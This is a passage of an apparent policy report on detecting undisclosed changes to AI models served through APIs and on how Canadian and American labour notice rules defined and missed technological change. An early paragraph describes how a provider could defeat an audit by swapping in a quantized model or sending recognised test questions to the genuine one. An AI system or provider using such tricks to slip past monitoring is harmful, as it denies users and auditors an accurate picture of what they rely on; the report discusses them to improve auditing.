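Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. The researchers had set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so chance alone would explain less than one of the eleven. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection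 and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat the test by replacing a model's answers with answers from a quantized copy. When they replaced a fifth of a large model's answers, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, its statistical power stayed below 20% even when they replaced every answer. Ordinary benchmarks were little help either, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

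Other researchers have tried to make text-only tests harder to fool. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API's answers with the probabilities that the auditor's own copy of the model assigns, so it works only for models with public weights. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that still look odd after the auditor allows for legitimate differences in settings, so it is better suited to catching a provider that swaps models on only some requests.

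### Cheap continuous monitoring

An audit that costs $1 becomes expensive if someone repeats it every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by using log probabilities, the numbers that indicate how likely the model considered each possible next token. Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the leading candidates. These fluctuate from request to request, so the method averages them over a batch and compares the averages:

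S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The auditor can use the same shuffling procedure to judge whether S is too large. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting changes in models served through APIs. B3IT sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so a model normally gives the same first token every time. But for some prompts, two tokens are effectively tied, and the model alternates between them. B3IT finds these prompts by trying thousands of short inputs three times each. A tiny change to the model's weights usually breaks the tie,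 and then only one of the two tokens appears.

The table compares the cost of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices. AUC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What the API must return | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| MMD test | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
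| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | Text | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The B3IT figure comes from a later trial on nine models instead of five, so it is only roughly comparable.

B3IT's error rates depend on how many samples the auditor takes. If two tokens are tied, there is a 25% chance that an unchanged model will give the same token in all three of three samples, which looks like a broken tie. With ten samples, the chance falls to 0.2%. B3IT instead takes three samples for each of five prompts and averages the differences, because spreading the samples across prompts works better for the same money.

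Both methods found changes in commercial services. Log probability tracking covered 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers. The researchers used a strict threshold, a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, but had no independent record to check the results against. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The tracking flagged a change in GPT-4o on Azure but none at OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. This is good evidence that OpenAI's API models were stable, though it doesn't cover ChatGPT.

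B3IT monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched Together AI's changelog entry for 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin considers small changes acceptable if providers disclose them, so that users can check whether their applications still work.

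Providers can make monitoring harder. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raised the cost of a monitoring method that uses one-token replies. OpenAI may have had unrelated reasons, and it did not impose the minimum on its own API. Public monitoring continues. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes Stability Arena, a website that publishes continuous test results and has recorded large differences between providers of nominally identical models.

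### How many prompts a behavioural threshold needs

These methods can detect that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. A rule that required notice of any detectable change would apply to a single step of fine-tuning, and perhaps to a new graphics chip. The size of the difference in a model's text only moderately predicts how much the change matters. In Gao and colleagues' audit, it explained about 39% of the variation in how far providers' scores on a coding test differed. Applying a threshold based on behaviour requires measuring that behaviour directly, which takes many more prompts than detecting a change does.

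Suppose a model gives unsafe advice in 2% of test conversations, and a rule requires notice if an update raises that to 3%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of prompts for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle term is the random variation in the two failure rates. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so small differences take many more prompts to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,100 prompts per version, but a rise from 2% to 2.5% takes about 13,800. For a rarer failure, a rise from 0.02% to 0.03% takes about 390,000.

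The 2% case is affordable if software can grade the answers. At $12 per million output tokens, the GPT-4.1 price that Chauvin and colleagues used, 7,600 500-token answers would cost about $46. Human graders spending two minutes per answer would need about 250 hours. For severe but rare failures, a threshold on the measured rate is nearly unworkable before release, and a rule would do better to rely on a record of what the provider changed or on user reports.

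The wording of the threshold also matters, because a provider that must give notice only after finding a statistically significant rise benefits from running a small test. With 500 prompts per version, it would catch a rise from 2% to 3% only about 17% of the time, and otherwise it could truthfully report no significant change. A better rule would require the provider to show that any rise is smaller than one percentage point. If the true rate had stayed at 2%, this would take about 2,400 prompts per version, again with a 5% error rate and 80% power. With a smaller test, the provider would be less likely to meet the requirement.

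Testing more behaviours also raises the chance of a false alarm. A provider that checks 20 unrelated behaviours at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one alarm when nothing has changed. To reduce that chance, it would need a stricter level for each behaviour, and therefore more prompts, or a second test to confirm any alarm.

A threshold on the share of changed answers must also allow for the same model answering a question differently when asked again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in which repeating a question to the same version produced a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A 5% threshold could therefore be crossed without any update. The paper also describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found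 that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. None of the drift studies the paper reviews states the smallest change its method could detect. A rule could require providers to report that figure with every result.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model's behaviour drifted even though Anthropic documents the identifier used as a fixed snapshot. One component of the bias being measured halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single summary score could have missed the drift. In June the model had reasoned before answering in 59% of trials, but in a later configuration meant to recover the June behaviour it did so in all of them. The paper recommends recording the date and some reference answers as well as the model's name.

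An updated model needs to be tested even if the old version did well. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing a model from the outside cannot guarantee that it will still behave as its developers intend once it has been updated. Comparing the two versions requires results from both, so if the provider has already retired the old one, the auditor needs answers saved before the update.

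## How Canadian labour boards and arbitrators defined technological change

An auditor can detect a changed model for a few dollars a year, but someone still has to decide whether the change matters. Canadian employers and unions have argued over a similar question for more than fifty years. In labour law, *technological change* means new equipment or methods that oblige an employer to notify a union. Labour boards apply the term when it appears in a statute, and arbitrators when it appears in a collective agreement, the contract between an employer and a union. Outside British Columbia, both have mostly read it narrowly. In two cases from the 1980s, the arbitrator found no technological change even though the employer had changed its software or the codes its machines used, and jobs or manual tasks had disappeared.

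### Why Canada legislated in 1972

In 1964 the Canadian National Railway decided to run trains straight through its terminal at Nakina, Ontario. Steam locomotives needed servicing about every 125 miles, so the railway had built terminals at that spacing, and crews worked from one to the next. A diesel could go up to 6,000 miles with little more than refuelling. The "run-through" would eliminate 50 jobs at Nakina within two years. The railway told the union on 14 September, six weeks before the first stage. The weekend before that stage began, railway workers booked off in protest, with about 3,000 off at the peak.

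The booking-off was an illegal strike, and the workers had no lawful alternative. Mitchell (1972) explains in *The Problem Posed by Technological Change to Industrial Relations* that Canadian collective agreements were closed, meaning that neither side could make the other bargain again until the agreement was up for renewal. In every jurisdiction except Saskatchewan, a strike before then was illegal. An employer could sign an agreement, then bring in machines that displaced a third of the workforce, and the union could not even insist on a discussion. Mitchell was a senior official in the Department of Labour, which had developed the new law, so the article partly defends that law.

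The government appointed Samuel Freedman, a Manitoba judge, to investigate. Freedman reported in 1965 that the railway had the right to act as it did, but that it should no longer have that right. The employees had agreed to work under one set of circumstances, which management then changed without asking them. Côté (1987), in *Changements technologiques et rapports collectifs du travail*, summarises the remedy Freedman proposed. The employer would give notice and negotiate before making a change. Either side could ask an arbitrator whether the change would substantially affect working conditions or have serious consequences for a significant number of employees. If so, the union could block it until the agreement was open for renewal. Otherwise, the employer could go ahead at once. Freedman thought employers could afford to protect their staff because the savings would continue after the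 one-time cost of protection.

The Woods task force, which reviewed Canadian labour law and reported in 1968, doubted that this would work outside the railways because businesses would not know in advance which changes an arbitrator would consider major. It also thought the distinction was artificial for an employee who lost a job. The task force preferred to let management make any change that the agreement did not forbid. Under its proposal, governments would help displaced workers retrain and move, and employers would give six months' notice of changes likely to cause large layoffs.

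Parliament kept Freedman's idea of reopening an agreement but not the union's veto. Employers had attacked the first version of the bill in 1971. Unions had supported it, but often without enthusiasm because they thought it defined technological change too narrowly, a concern that later rulings confirmed.

### What the Canada Labour Code requires

The 1972 provisions have since been amended and renumbered as sections 51 to 55 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985). They apply to unionised employers under federal jurisdiction, such as railways, airlines and banks.

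Section 51 defines technological change in two parts joined by "and", so both are required. The employer introduces equipment or material "of a different nature or kind" from what it used before, and it changes how it carries on its work in a way directly related to that equipment or material. A new machine that leaves the work unchanged does not count, nor does a new way of working with the old machines.

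Section 52 requires an employer to give the union written notice at least 120 days before a technological change that is "likely to affect" the job security or working conditions of a significant number of the employees covered by the agreement. Parliament extended this period from 90 to 120 days in 1984. The notice must state the nature and date of the change, the approximate number and type of employees it is likely to affect, and the likely effect on them. If the union asks, the employer must also provide a detailed description of the change, the reasons for it, and the names of the employees likely to be affected first.

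Under section 54, a union that receives notice has 30 days to ask the federal labour board for permission to reopen the agreement. The Board may give permission only if the change is likely to affect a significant number of employees "substantially and adversely", which is a higher threshold than the one for notice. Section 55 bars the employer from making the change while the Board considers the request. If the Board grants permission, the employer must wait until the two sides reach an agreement or are legally free to strike or lock out. The talks concern how to help employees adjust. A legal scholar whom Côté quotes thought that a strike to stop the change itself would probably be unlawful.

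Suppose an airline installs a new scheduling system that moves 200 of its 500 agents to different shifts at the same pay. The system affects their conditions of employment, so the union should get notice. Whether it affects them substantially and adversely is debatable, and the Board might well refuse to reopen the agreement. A system that improved everyone's shifts would also require notice but would give no ground for bargaining. Giving notice is less burdensome than bargaining and has a lower threshold, an arrangement that also seems to suit AI updates.

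Under section 53, a union has 30 days to complain that an employer failed to give notice, counted from when the union knew or should have known about the failure. The Board can halt the change for up to 120 days and order the employer to take back displaced employees and reimburse their lost pay. If it finds a breach, it must also treat its order as the missing notice and let the union bargain. As section 53 is worded, the union can get this permission without showing a substantial and adverse effect, so an employer that skips notice loses the protection of that higher threshold. This penalty is sensible, but a union could easily miss the 30-day deadline when the change is in software that looks the same on the screen.

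### Rulings on what kind of change counts

The best accounts of the early rulings are the Economic Council of Canada's *Innovation and Jobs in Canada* (1987) and Peirce's *Collective Bargaining Over Technological Change in Canada* (1987). Peirce did the research for the Council's report, so the two are not independent, and both consider the rulings too restrictive. Arbitrators were also interpreting different agreements, so an award under one does not settle the meaning of another.

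In 1971, before the federal law existed, an arbitration board considered Prince George Pulp and Paper's decision to shut down its barking and chipping operation. The board found "no change of any kind in technology", although some machines might have become faster, more powerful or larger. The Council cites the case as an example of the strictest test, under which a change counts only if the employer brings in technology completely different from anything already in the workplace. An improvement in degree never counts under this test, however large, so a new version of a language model would not count even if it did twice as much of a clerk's work as the previous version.

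In the University of Toronto Library case of 1983, the library changed its software and then laid off six workers. Its agreement was unusually strong for Canada, with advance notice, consultation, retraining and an employment guarantee for regular staff, but it did not define technological change. The arbitrator accepted that several definitions were possible but ruled that the software changes fell outside the agreement.

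The Council also reports a second ground for this result. The arbitrator apparently accepted that a significant change had taken place but not that it had a significant effect, because the library had rescheduled work at about the same time. This ground is hard to reconcile with the first, since the effects would be irrelevant if software fell outside the clause. If the second ground decided the case, a union with clearer evidence of the effects might have won. The case is therefore weaker authority against software claims than it first appears.

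Canada Post's machines sorted mail by postal code, so staff had to sort uncoded letters by hand. Canada Post then invented dummy codes, called "phantom codes", such as R4R 4R4 for Winnipeg. These let the machines sort uncoded letters too, which eliminated one stage of hand sorting. The union complained that it had not received the 120 days' notice its agreement required. The agreement's definition of technological change had three elements: equipment different in "nature, type or quantity", a related change in how Canada Post processed mail, and a change in work methods or postal operations affecting at least one employee.

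The arbitrator, Kenneth Swan, ruled in 1985 that all three elements had to be present. Canada Post had reprogrammed its machines and in some places added bins, which Swan did not regard as new or modified equipment. An earlier arbitrator, David Beatty, had read the clause the same way, and Swan thought that should have settled the matter. But Rodrigue Blouin, a Quebec arbitrator, had held in another Canada Post case that any one of the three elements was enough. He considered a reorganisation of work as much a technological change as a new machine. He reasoned that if the parties had wanted to require all three elements, they would have listed them with an "and" after each. Swan objected that this reading would apply the clause to almost every management decision at the post office and trivialise a protection meant for changes in technology.

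Swan's objection has some force, since an agreement that singles out technological change presumably means something narrower than change in general. The result is still open to question, because the definition covered equipment different in quantity, and extra bins are arguably that. Blouin's reading would in any case be hard to apply to the federal Code, which does have an "and".

Prince Rupert Grain is the case where a union won on the definition of technological change. Staff at the company's old terminal used a blackboard to track what each bin held. At the new one, computers ran almost everything, and the workforce fell by nearly three-quarters. In 1984 the federal Board readily found that this was a technological change. Its vice-chairman, Brian Keller, compared the move to going "from the horse and buggy age to the jet age". A union is unlikely to miss a change this large. The union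 also gained almost nothing from the ruling. According to Côté, the Board decided that letters the two sides had already exchanged amounted to notice, and it saw no need to do more because they were already negotiating.

Arbitrators sometimes read the term broadly. In 1983 the Metropolitan Toronto Library Board cancelled a computer project, installed less advanced equipment and demoted a programmer. Its collective agreement did not precisely define technological change. The arbitrator, Pamela Picher, ruled that the switch qualified because the parties would have written "technological improvement" if they had meant only that. By the same reasoning, an AI provider's return to an older model, or its switch to a smaller and cheaper one, would count as a change.

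### British Columbia's wider test

British Columbia's labour code of the 1970s defined technological change much more widely. As Côté quotes it, the definition included an employer's introduction of "a change in his work, undertaking or business", a change in equipment or material, or a related change in how the employer operated. Any one of these was enough, so a reorganisation could count without any new machine.

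The Eurocan Pulp & Paper rulings of 1982 and 1983 show the difference. Eurocan closed the mill that made its wood chips and got them from an outside supplier instead. The company argued that it had done so for economic reasons, but the province's labour board answered that employers make most technological changes for economic reasons and held that the closure was one. Prince George Pulp and Paper, in the same province, had also stopped chipping wood, but arbitrators in that case had found no technological change. The facts may have differed in other ways, but the new definition is the most likely reason for the opposite result.

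In the 1979 Tahsis case, some production workers also loaded ships, but their agreement let them refuse to handle deep-sea barges, a task outside their normal duties. When talks about the barges broke down, they refused to handle them for 11 days, and the company gave them no production shifts during that time. An arbitrator ordered the company to pay them. The board accepted that a right to refuse new tasks was in effect a technological change provision, but it warned against treating the case as a precedent on the wider meaning of a strike.

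Boards and arbitrators in the province were also more flexible about how large the effect on employment had to be. They sometimes considered indirect effects, and sometimes treated the layoff of a single worker as significant. The federal Board, by contrast, in one case compared layoffs with the whole workforce under the agreement.

This definition covered almost any kind of change, but the default remedy was fairly mild. Every agreement had to include a way to settle disputes about adjusting to technological change without a strike, usually by arbitration. An arbitration board could halt a change for 90 days or order new bargaining only if the change both affected a significant number of employees and significantly altered the basis on which the parties had negotiated their agreement.

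British Columbia has since dropped the requirement that the change be technological. HR Insider reports that Section 54 of the province's present Labour Relations Code covers any "measure, policy, practice or change" that affects the job security or working conditions of a significant number of unionised employees. The employer must give 60 days' notice, and the two sides must then meet in good faith to try to develop an adjustment plan. If they cannot agree, either side can ask for a mediator, who may recommend what the plan should include, according to the B.C. Labour Relations Board's *Labour Adjustment Plans*.

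Section 54 does not depend on whether software is equipment. A 2024 ruling on a Tolko Industries mill, discussed in Mondaq's *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, dealt instead with what meeting in good faith requires, which is closer to what employees care about. But the duty to try to agree is weaker than a right to bargain, and the BC Federation of Labour (2024) has asked the province to make negotiated plans compulsory.

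The table applies each test to an employer that installs new software on its existing machines. Under the three statutory tests, the result would also depend on how many employees were affected, whereas the Canada Post definition required only one.

| Rule | What has to change | Would new software be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada Labour Code, section 51 | Equipment or material, and the related way of working | Only if software is itself "equipment or material" |
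| Canada Post agreement, Swan's reading | Equipment, mail processing and work methods together | Probably not |
| Canada Post agreement, Blouin's reading | Any one of those three | Yes, if it changed work methods |
| British Columbia's former code | Work, equipment or material | Yes |
| British Columbia's present section 54 | Any measure, policy or practice | Yes |

### What an equipment test misses

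An equipment test depends on what the employer has installed, but employees are affected by changes to their work. In 1971 the two usually went together, because a mill generally had to buy a machine to change how it worked. Canada Post showed that an employer could automate a stage of work by reprogramming machines it already owned. Most AI updates resemble phantom codes more than a new grain terminal.

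An airline might answer customers with a chatbot that runs on a vendor's servers. If the vendor replaced the underlying model with one that handled twice as many enquiries, the airline could need far fewer agents without having bought a machine or installed anything. Section 51 does not rule out a board's deciding that the new model is "equipment or material" of a different kind, but the library and phantom codes awards suggest that it is not.

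Section 51 may also not apply to the airline because it covers only changes that an employer introduces, and here the vendor made the change. The federal Board rejected some early applications because the employer had not made the change. If the vendor updates the model without telling the airline, the airline cannot give 120 days' notice. Notice to employees about AI updates therefore depends on the vendor notifying the employer first.

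The definition also handles gradual change poorly. Section 51 compares new equipment with what the employer used previously, but sets no date for the comparison. Prince Rupert Grain went from a blackboard to computers in one move. If it had computerised the old terminal one function at a time over ten years, each step might have looked like a modest improvement on the last. The Economic Council observed that most technological change is incremental, affects a minority of the workforce at any one time and happens alongside other changes.

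British Columbia's former code and Manitoba's labour law both had a better baseline for this problem because they referred to changes that significantly altered the basis on which the parties had negotiated their agreement. An arbitrator could then compare the workplace with its state when the agreement was signed, so small changes would add up until the next round of bargaining. Comparing an AI model with the last fully tested version would work the same way.

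The equipment test offers certainty, because an employer knows when it has bought a machine and both sides can usually agree on the date. It is much harder to say when a series of small adjustments has become a new way of working. The Woods task force criticised Freedman's formula with this kind of uncertainty in mind. Managers also need room to improve methods. If every reprogramming of a sorting machine required four months' notice, Canada Post would have to wait that long to fix known inefficiencies, while a non-union competitor would not have to wait.

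These arguments work better against delay and reopened bargaining than against notice. Under the federal Code, the duty to inform comes with a 120-day wait and the prospect of a strike during the term of the agreement, so a board that widens the definition applies all three to more changes. Swan and Beatty may have read their clause narrowly partly because it had such large consequences. A rule that required only prompt notice of small changes could use a wider definition. Some evidence also suggests that telling workers early does little harm. A European Community study cited by the Council found that workers with advance information mostly did not use it to hold up new technology, and that their input sped up innovation as often as it slowed it.

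### Newer agreements and AI

Unions and employers could settle the matter by defining the term in their agreements, but few used to do so. In Peirce's sample of agreements, which covered workplaces with fewer than 500 workers, about 5% defined it. Without a definition, the result depends on the arbitrator, as the two Toronto library cases show.

Contract language seems to have changed little since. In *Technological changes in the era of digitalization*, Montreuil and Foucher (2023) studied more than 500 collective agreements for office workers in Canadian healthcare and manufacturing, all signed between 2000 and 2020, before ChatGPT's release. Employers' obligations over technological change ranged from none to strict, and the provisions remained stable over the two decades. These findings concern what employers must do, not how the agreements define technological change. Their own definition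 includes new digital tools, systems and automated processes, which would plainly cover software, but an arbitrator has to apply the words in the agreement.

No Canadian award from 2020 to 2026 appears to have decided whether a technological change clause covers an AI system or an update to one, although a little-noticed award may exist. In December 2024 a panel at Lancaster House's *Toronto Bargaining in the Broader Public Sector Conference* (2024) asked whether standard clauses deal adequately with AI. Its reading list included model contract language, guides and commentary on that question, but no awards. The recent awards it did list were about surveillance and privacy. In 2021, for example, an arbitrator ruled against a timesheet system that required daily selfies and tracked employees through their own phones, and in 2023 another arbitrator allowed a biometric attendance system. Unions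 can therefore challenge some workplace technology without a technological change clause, but these cases depend on whether a system is reasonable and give no right to advance notice of an update.

Employers may be failing to give notice despite the lack of awards. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), the country's largest union, states in its *Submission to the Social Affairs, Science and Technology Committee* (2026) that employers regularly introduce AI without informing workers or their unions. CUPE has an obvious interest in the matter and gives no figures for how often this happens. It reports job losses among television captioners, medical transcriptionists and hospital dispatchers. It wants laws requiring employers to inform and consult unions before introducing any AI system and to negotiate over the harms of technological change. It also asks for yearly information about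 the AI in use. A yearly report could show how small updates had added up, even if no single notice would mention them, as long as employers knew about the updates.

Legislators have moved slowly. Ontario's labour relations statute has no provisions on technological change, and in a prize-winning student essay, *(Organized) work and Industry 4.0*, Blair (2025) argues for adopting some from the federal Code. Copying section 51 unchanged would also import its equipment test. The Tyee's *Is BC Doing Enough to Protect Workers from AI* (2025) reports that a government-appointed panel in British Columbia recommended adding technological change, productivity and the reorganisation of work to the subjects on which employers and unions regularly consult. Sandra Banister, who represented workers' interests on the panel, dissented because she wanted stronger measures to encourage consultation on AI.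 The government was still considering its response in July 2025.

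## How employers stayed outside notice rules

An employer that had clearly made a technological change could still owe its staff nothing under the notice rules. Canadian unions lost cases because too few people had lost work, because the layoffs also had other causes, because the collective agreement applied instead of the statute, or because they applied too late. More recent American and French examples involve layoffs spread over several months, an unticked box on a state form, and a rollout that the employer described as a trial.

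### The record before Canadian labour boards

By the mid-1980s, four Canadian jurisdictions had laws on technological change. The Economic Council of Canada counted the applications unions had made under them.

| Jurisdiction | Period | Applications | Union successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 1973 to 1981 | 12 | 0 |
| Federal | April 1982 to March 1986 | 12 | 1 |
| Manitoba | To the mid-1980s | 0 | 0 |
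| Saskatchewan | To 1985 | 17 | 0 |
| British Columbia | To the mid-1980s | 9 | 4 |

Peirce puts the later federal figure at 13 applications, also with one success. In that case, Prince Rupert Grain, the union gained almost nothing from the ruling. In Saskatchewan, unions withdrew five of 17 applications, the board found no technological change in one, and it dismissed the other 11. Four of the 17 failed because the change affected too few employees.

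These aren't ordinary success rates, because a union had no reason to apply if its employer gave notice and negotiated, and a union that withdrew its application may have settled. Nine applications are also too few for a precise estimate. Still, the gap between four successes in nine applications and one in 41 is hard to attribute to chance, and British Columbia's law differed from the others in ways that would explain it.

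In the Council's survey of about 1,000 workplaces, 80% of the unionised ones had introduced new technology within five years, yet the federal board was getting only about three applications a year.

Peirce concludes that employers outside British Columbia often avoided the issue. They had a motive, since employer groups had opposed both the principle and the details of the federal law. But the case summaries mostly show what a board or arbitrator decided, and very little about what the employer had planned. If a company installs a computer and lays off some clerks, a board's later finding that the number was too small to require notice doesn't by itself mean the company evaded the law. The company may have done exactly what it would have done without any law. Whether an employer intended to evade the law matters for penalties, because it would be harsh to punish an employer for relying on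 a board's own reading. Intent matters much less for drafting the law, since the clerks get no notice in either case.

### Opt-out clauses

As Peirce describes the federal law, its technological change provisions did not apply if the collective agreement excluded them or contained provisions "intended to assist" employees in adjusting to technological change. Marc Lapointe, who chaired the federal board, thought these exemptions were one reason the board received so few applications.

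The wording about assistance favored employers because it concerned a clause's purpose and set no minimum for how much the clause helped. Under a 1969 agreement at the Quebec North Shore and Labrador Railway, an employee on layoff could take severance pay of half a week's earnings for each year of service, or five weeks' pay after ten years. A clause that modest could arguably have displaced a right to 90 days' notice and new talks.

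There is little sign that the exemptions encouraged bargaining, though Parliament may have hoped they would. Between 1972 and 1978, the share of large Canadian agreements with a clause on advance notice or consultation rose only from 27.4% to 28.5%, and the share with a retraining clause fell slightly. The share with a clause protecting employment rose more, from 12.1% to 18.1%. These are national figures, so the effect could have been larger in the places that had legislated.

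British Columbia's labour code contained no opt-out. If an agreement lacked the compulsory procedure for settling disputes over technological change, the labour minister could add one. In 1983 the province's labour board held that Eurocan could not contract out of the requirement. Eurocan's case is the clearest attempt at avoidance in the Canadian record, though the union has normally signed any clause in a collective agreement too.

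As a compromise, Saskatchewan exempted an employer only if the collective agreement included a procedure for negotiating and settling disputes about technology. Unions there still won nothing, so narrowing the exemption is evidently not enough when the other thresholds are high.

A union may prefer guaranteed jobs to a right to notice, and a ban on opting out would prevent it from making that trade. Of 43 large pulp and paper agreements in 1985, all but one guaranteed employment or earnings, and most of the industry's protections predated the legislation. A drafter could allow such bargains by listing the minimum that a substitute clause must provide, such as a notice period and a route to arbitration. The list would need updating, and some employers would offer only the minimum.

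### Measuring layoffs against the whole workforce

Manitoba Pool Elevators, a grain company, computerised its record-keeping and laid off more than half of its clerical group. In 1985 the federal board accepted that this was a technological change. It did not accept that the change affected a "significant number" of employees, because it compared the layoffs with everyone covered by the collective agreement, only about 4% of whom had lost their jobs.

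The clerks could hardly have won on that comparison. If more than half of them made up 4% of the workforce, the whole group was less than 8% of it. The company could have abolished clerical work and still fallen far short of 20%, the share that Saskatchewan required where an employer had more than 30 staff. Employers and unions could at least tell in advance whether a change met Saskatchewan's threshold. The federal law set no percentage, and the board treated a number of employees as a share of the workforce, even though forty lost jobs are the same number whether an agreement covers 80 people or 1,000.

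The board chose this denominator, and nothing in the Council's account suggests that the company had arranged its workforce to lower the figure. A rule could remove that choice by measuring the effect within each occupation, for example by requiring notice when a change displaces a fifth of any job category. In an office with four clerks, however, a single departure is 25%, enough to require notice. A minimum of, say, five people would exempt very small changes, but it would also leave out small workplaces. Employers also decide how to divide staff into categories, so a drafter would have to fix the categories at the date of the collective agreement.

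A count of layoffs also misses people who keep their jobs but lose part of their work. Pacific Western Airlines had its customer service agents enter flight movements into a new computer system instead of reporting them to dispatchers, who had controlled that information. In 1977 an arbitration board found the effect "too minimal to affect the security and integrity of the dispatchers".

Averaging can hide the effects of a model update just as it hid the clerks. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in every language, and an update cuts that to 45% in a language used for 4% of the questions. Overall accuracy falls only to 88.2%, so a rule requiring notice of a two-point drop would not apply. The remedy is again to measure each group separately, but each group then needs its own test questions, often thousands, and somebody has to choose the groups before knowing which one the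 update will harm.

### Splitting a layoff into smaller ones

Employers can also stay below the notice thresholds by spreading layoffs over time. The main American notice law, the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, generally requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A layoff counts as a mass layoff if, within 30 days, at least 500 people at one site lose their jobs, or at least 50 if they make up at least a third of the staff there. Employers must also give notice before closing a plant, or a unit within it, if at least 50 people will lose their jobs.

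New York's version of the WARN Act is stricter. It requires 90 days' notice when layoffs within 30 days affect at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

Suppose a site has 120 full-time employees, and the employer lays off 45 in January and 45 in March. Neither round reaches the federal minimum of 50, but together they remove three-quarters of the staff. The Act counts such rounds together if they fall within 90 days of each other. The employer must then give notice unless it can show that the rounds had separate and distinct causes and that it was not trying to evade the Act.

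This is probably the best solution to the problem of intent in any of these laws. The employer, who knows why it made the cuts, has to explain them, so employees don't have to find a memo about avoiding the threshold. The burden falls mainly on honest employers. Before each small layoff, a company has to look back over the previous 90 days and ahead to the next 90. If it loses two customers in successive months and cuts jobs each time, it must be able to prove that the two rounds of layoffs were unrelated. It may give notice of layoffs that never happen, to be safe.

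An employer that waits more than 90 days between rounds of layoffs can still avoid the notice requirement. A longer window would catch more of these cases but also include more unrelated layoffs.

A provider could also avoid a 90-day window by splitting a large model update into small ones and spacing them out. But if each update were compared with the last fully tested version, the changes would still add up no matter how long the provider waited. That kind of baseline is harder to use in labour law, because a workforce also grows and shrinks for reasons unrelated to the employer's decisions.

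### Layoffs with more than one cause

In 1975 an arbitration board considered the case of an employee whom Reichhold Chemical had laid off after several changes in the office. The company had set up a secretarial pool, altered job functions, made a part-time worker full-time and replaced a computer terminal with a new machine. The board counted only the new machine as technological change. It held that the contract's protections applied only if technology was the primary cause of the job loss, so they did not cover this layoff.

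If four changes contribute equally to a layoff, none of them is the primary cause. Under a primary-cause test, an employer that reorganises the whole office while installing new equipment is therefore less likely to owe notice than one that only installs the equipment. The accounts of the case don't suggest that Reichhold combined its changes for this reason. But technological change seldom comes alone, so the test will exclude many ordinary cases even when employers aren't trying to avoid giving notice.

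Arbitrators could separate the causes of layoffs when they tried. After two newspapers in Victoria, British Columbia, merged, the Canadian Newspapers Company laid off 24 people. In 1980 an arbitrator attributed only four of the layoffs to the merger and ordered the company to reinstate the other 20 people because a 1974 technological change clause protected them.

A drafter could require only that technology contributed to the layoff, or could presume that layoffs soon after a new system arrives result from it unless the employer proves otherwise. Either rule would reach much further than the Reichhold test, perhaps too far. Software plays some part in most office work, so a very weak causal test turns a rule about technology into a rule about layoffs in general. British Columbia has more or less accepted this by dropping the requirement that a change be technological. Legislators who want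 to know how technology in particular affects jobs still need somebody to identify the cause.

### New York's automation question

In January 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information from companies filing WARN notices, and in March the department added a question to the form. Employers now tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology, according to the National Law Review. Contributing to layoffs is a much lower threshold than the one in Reichhold.

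Nobody appears to have admitted to clearing it. In nearly a year the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting almost 28,300 employees, and none gave AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*

Employers may be concealing AI's role in layoffs. *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) identified their reluctance to admit it as an obstacle before the form changed. National figures lend this suspicion some support, since companies evidently do blame AI when they announce layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts in 2026 for which employers cited AI, or 21% of all cuts up to November (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

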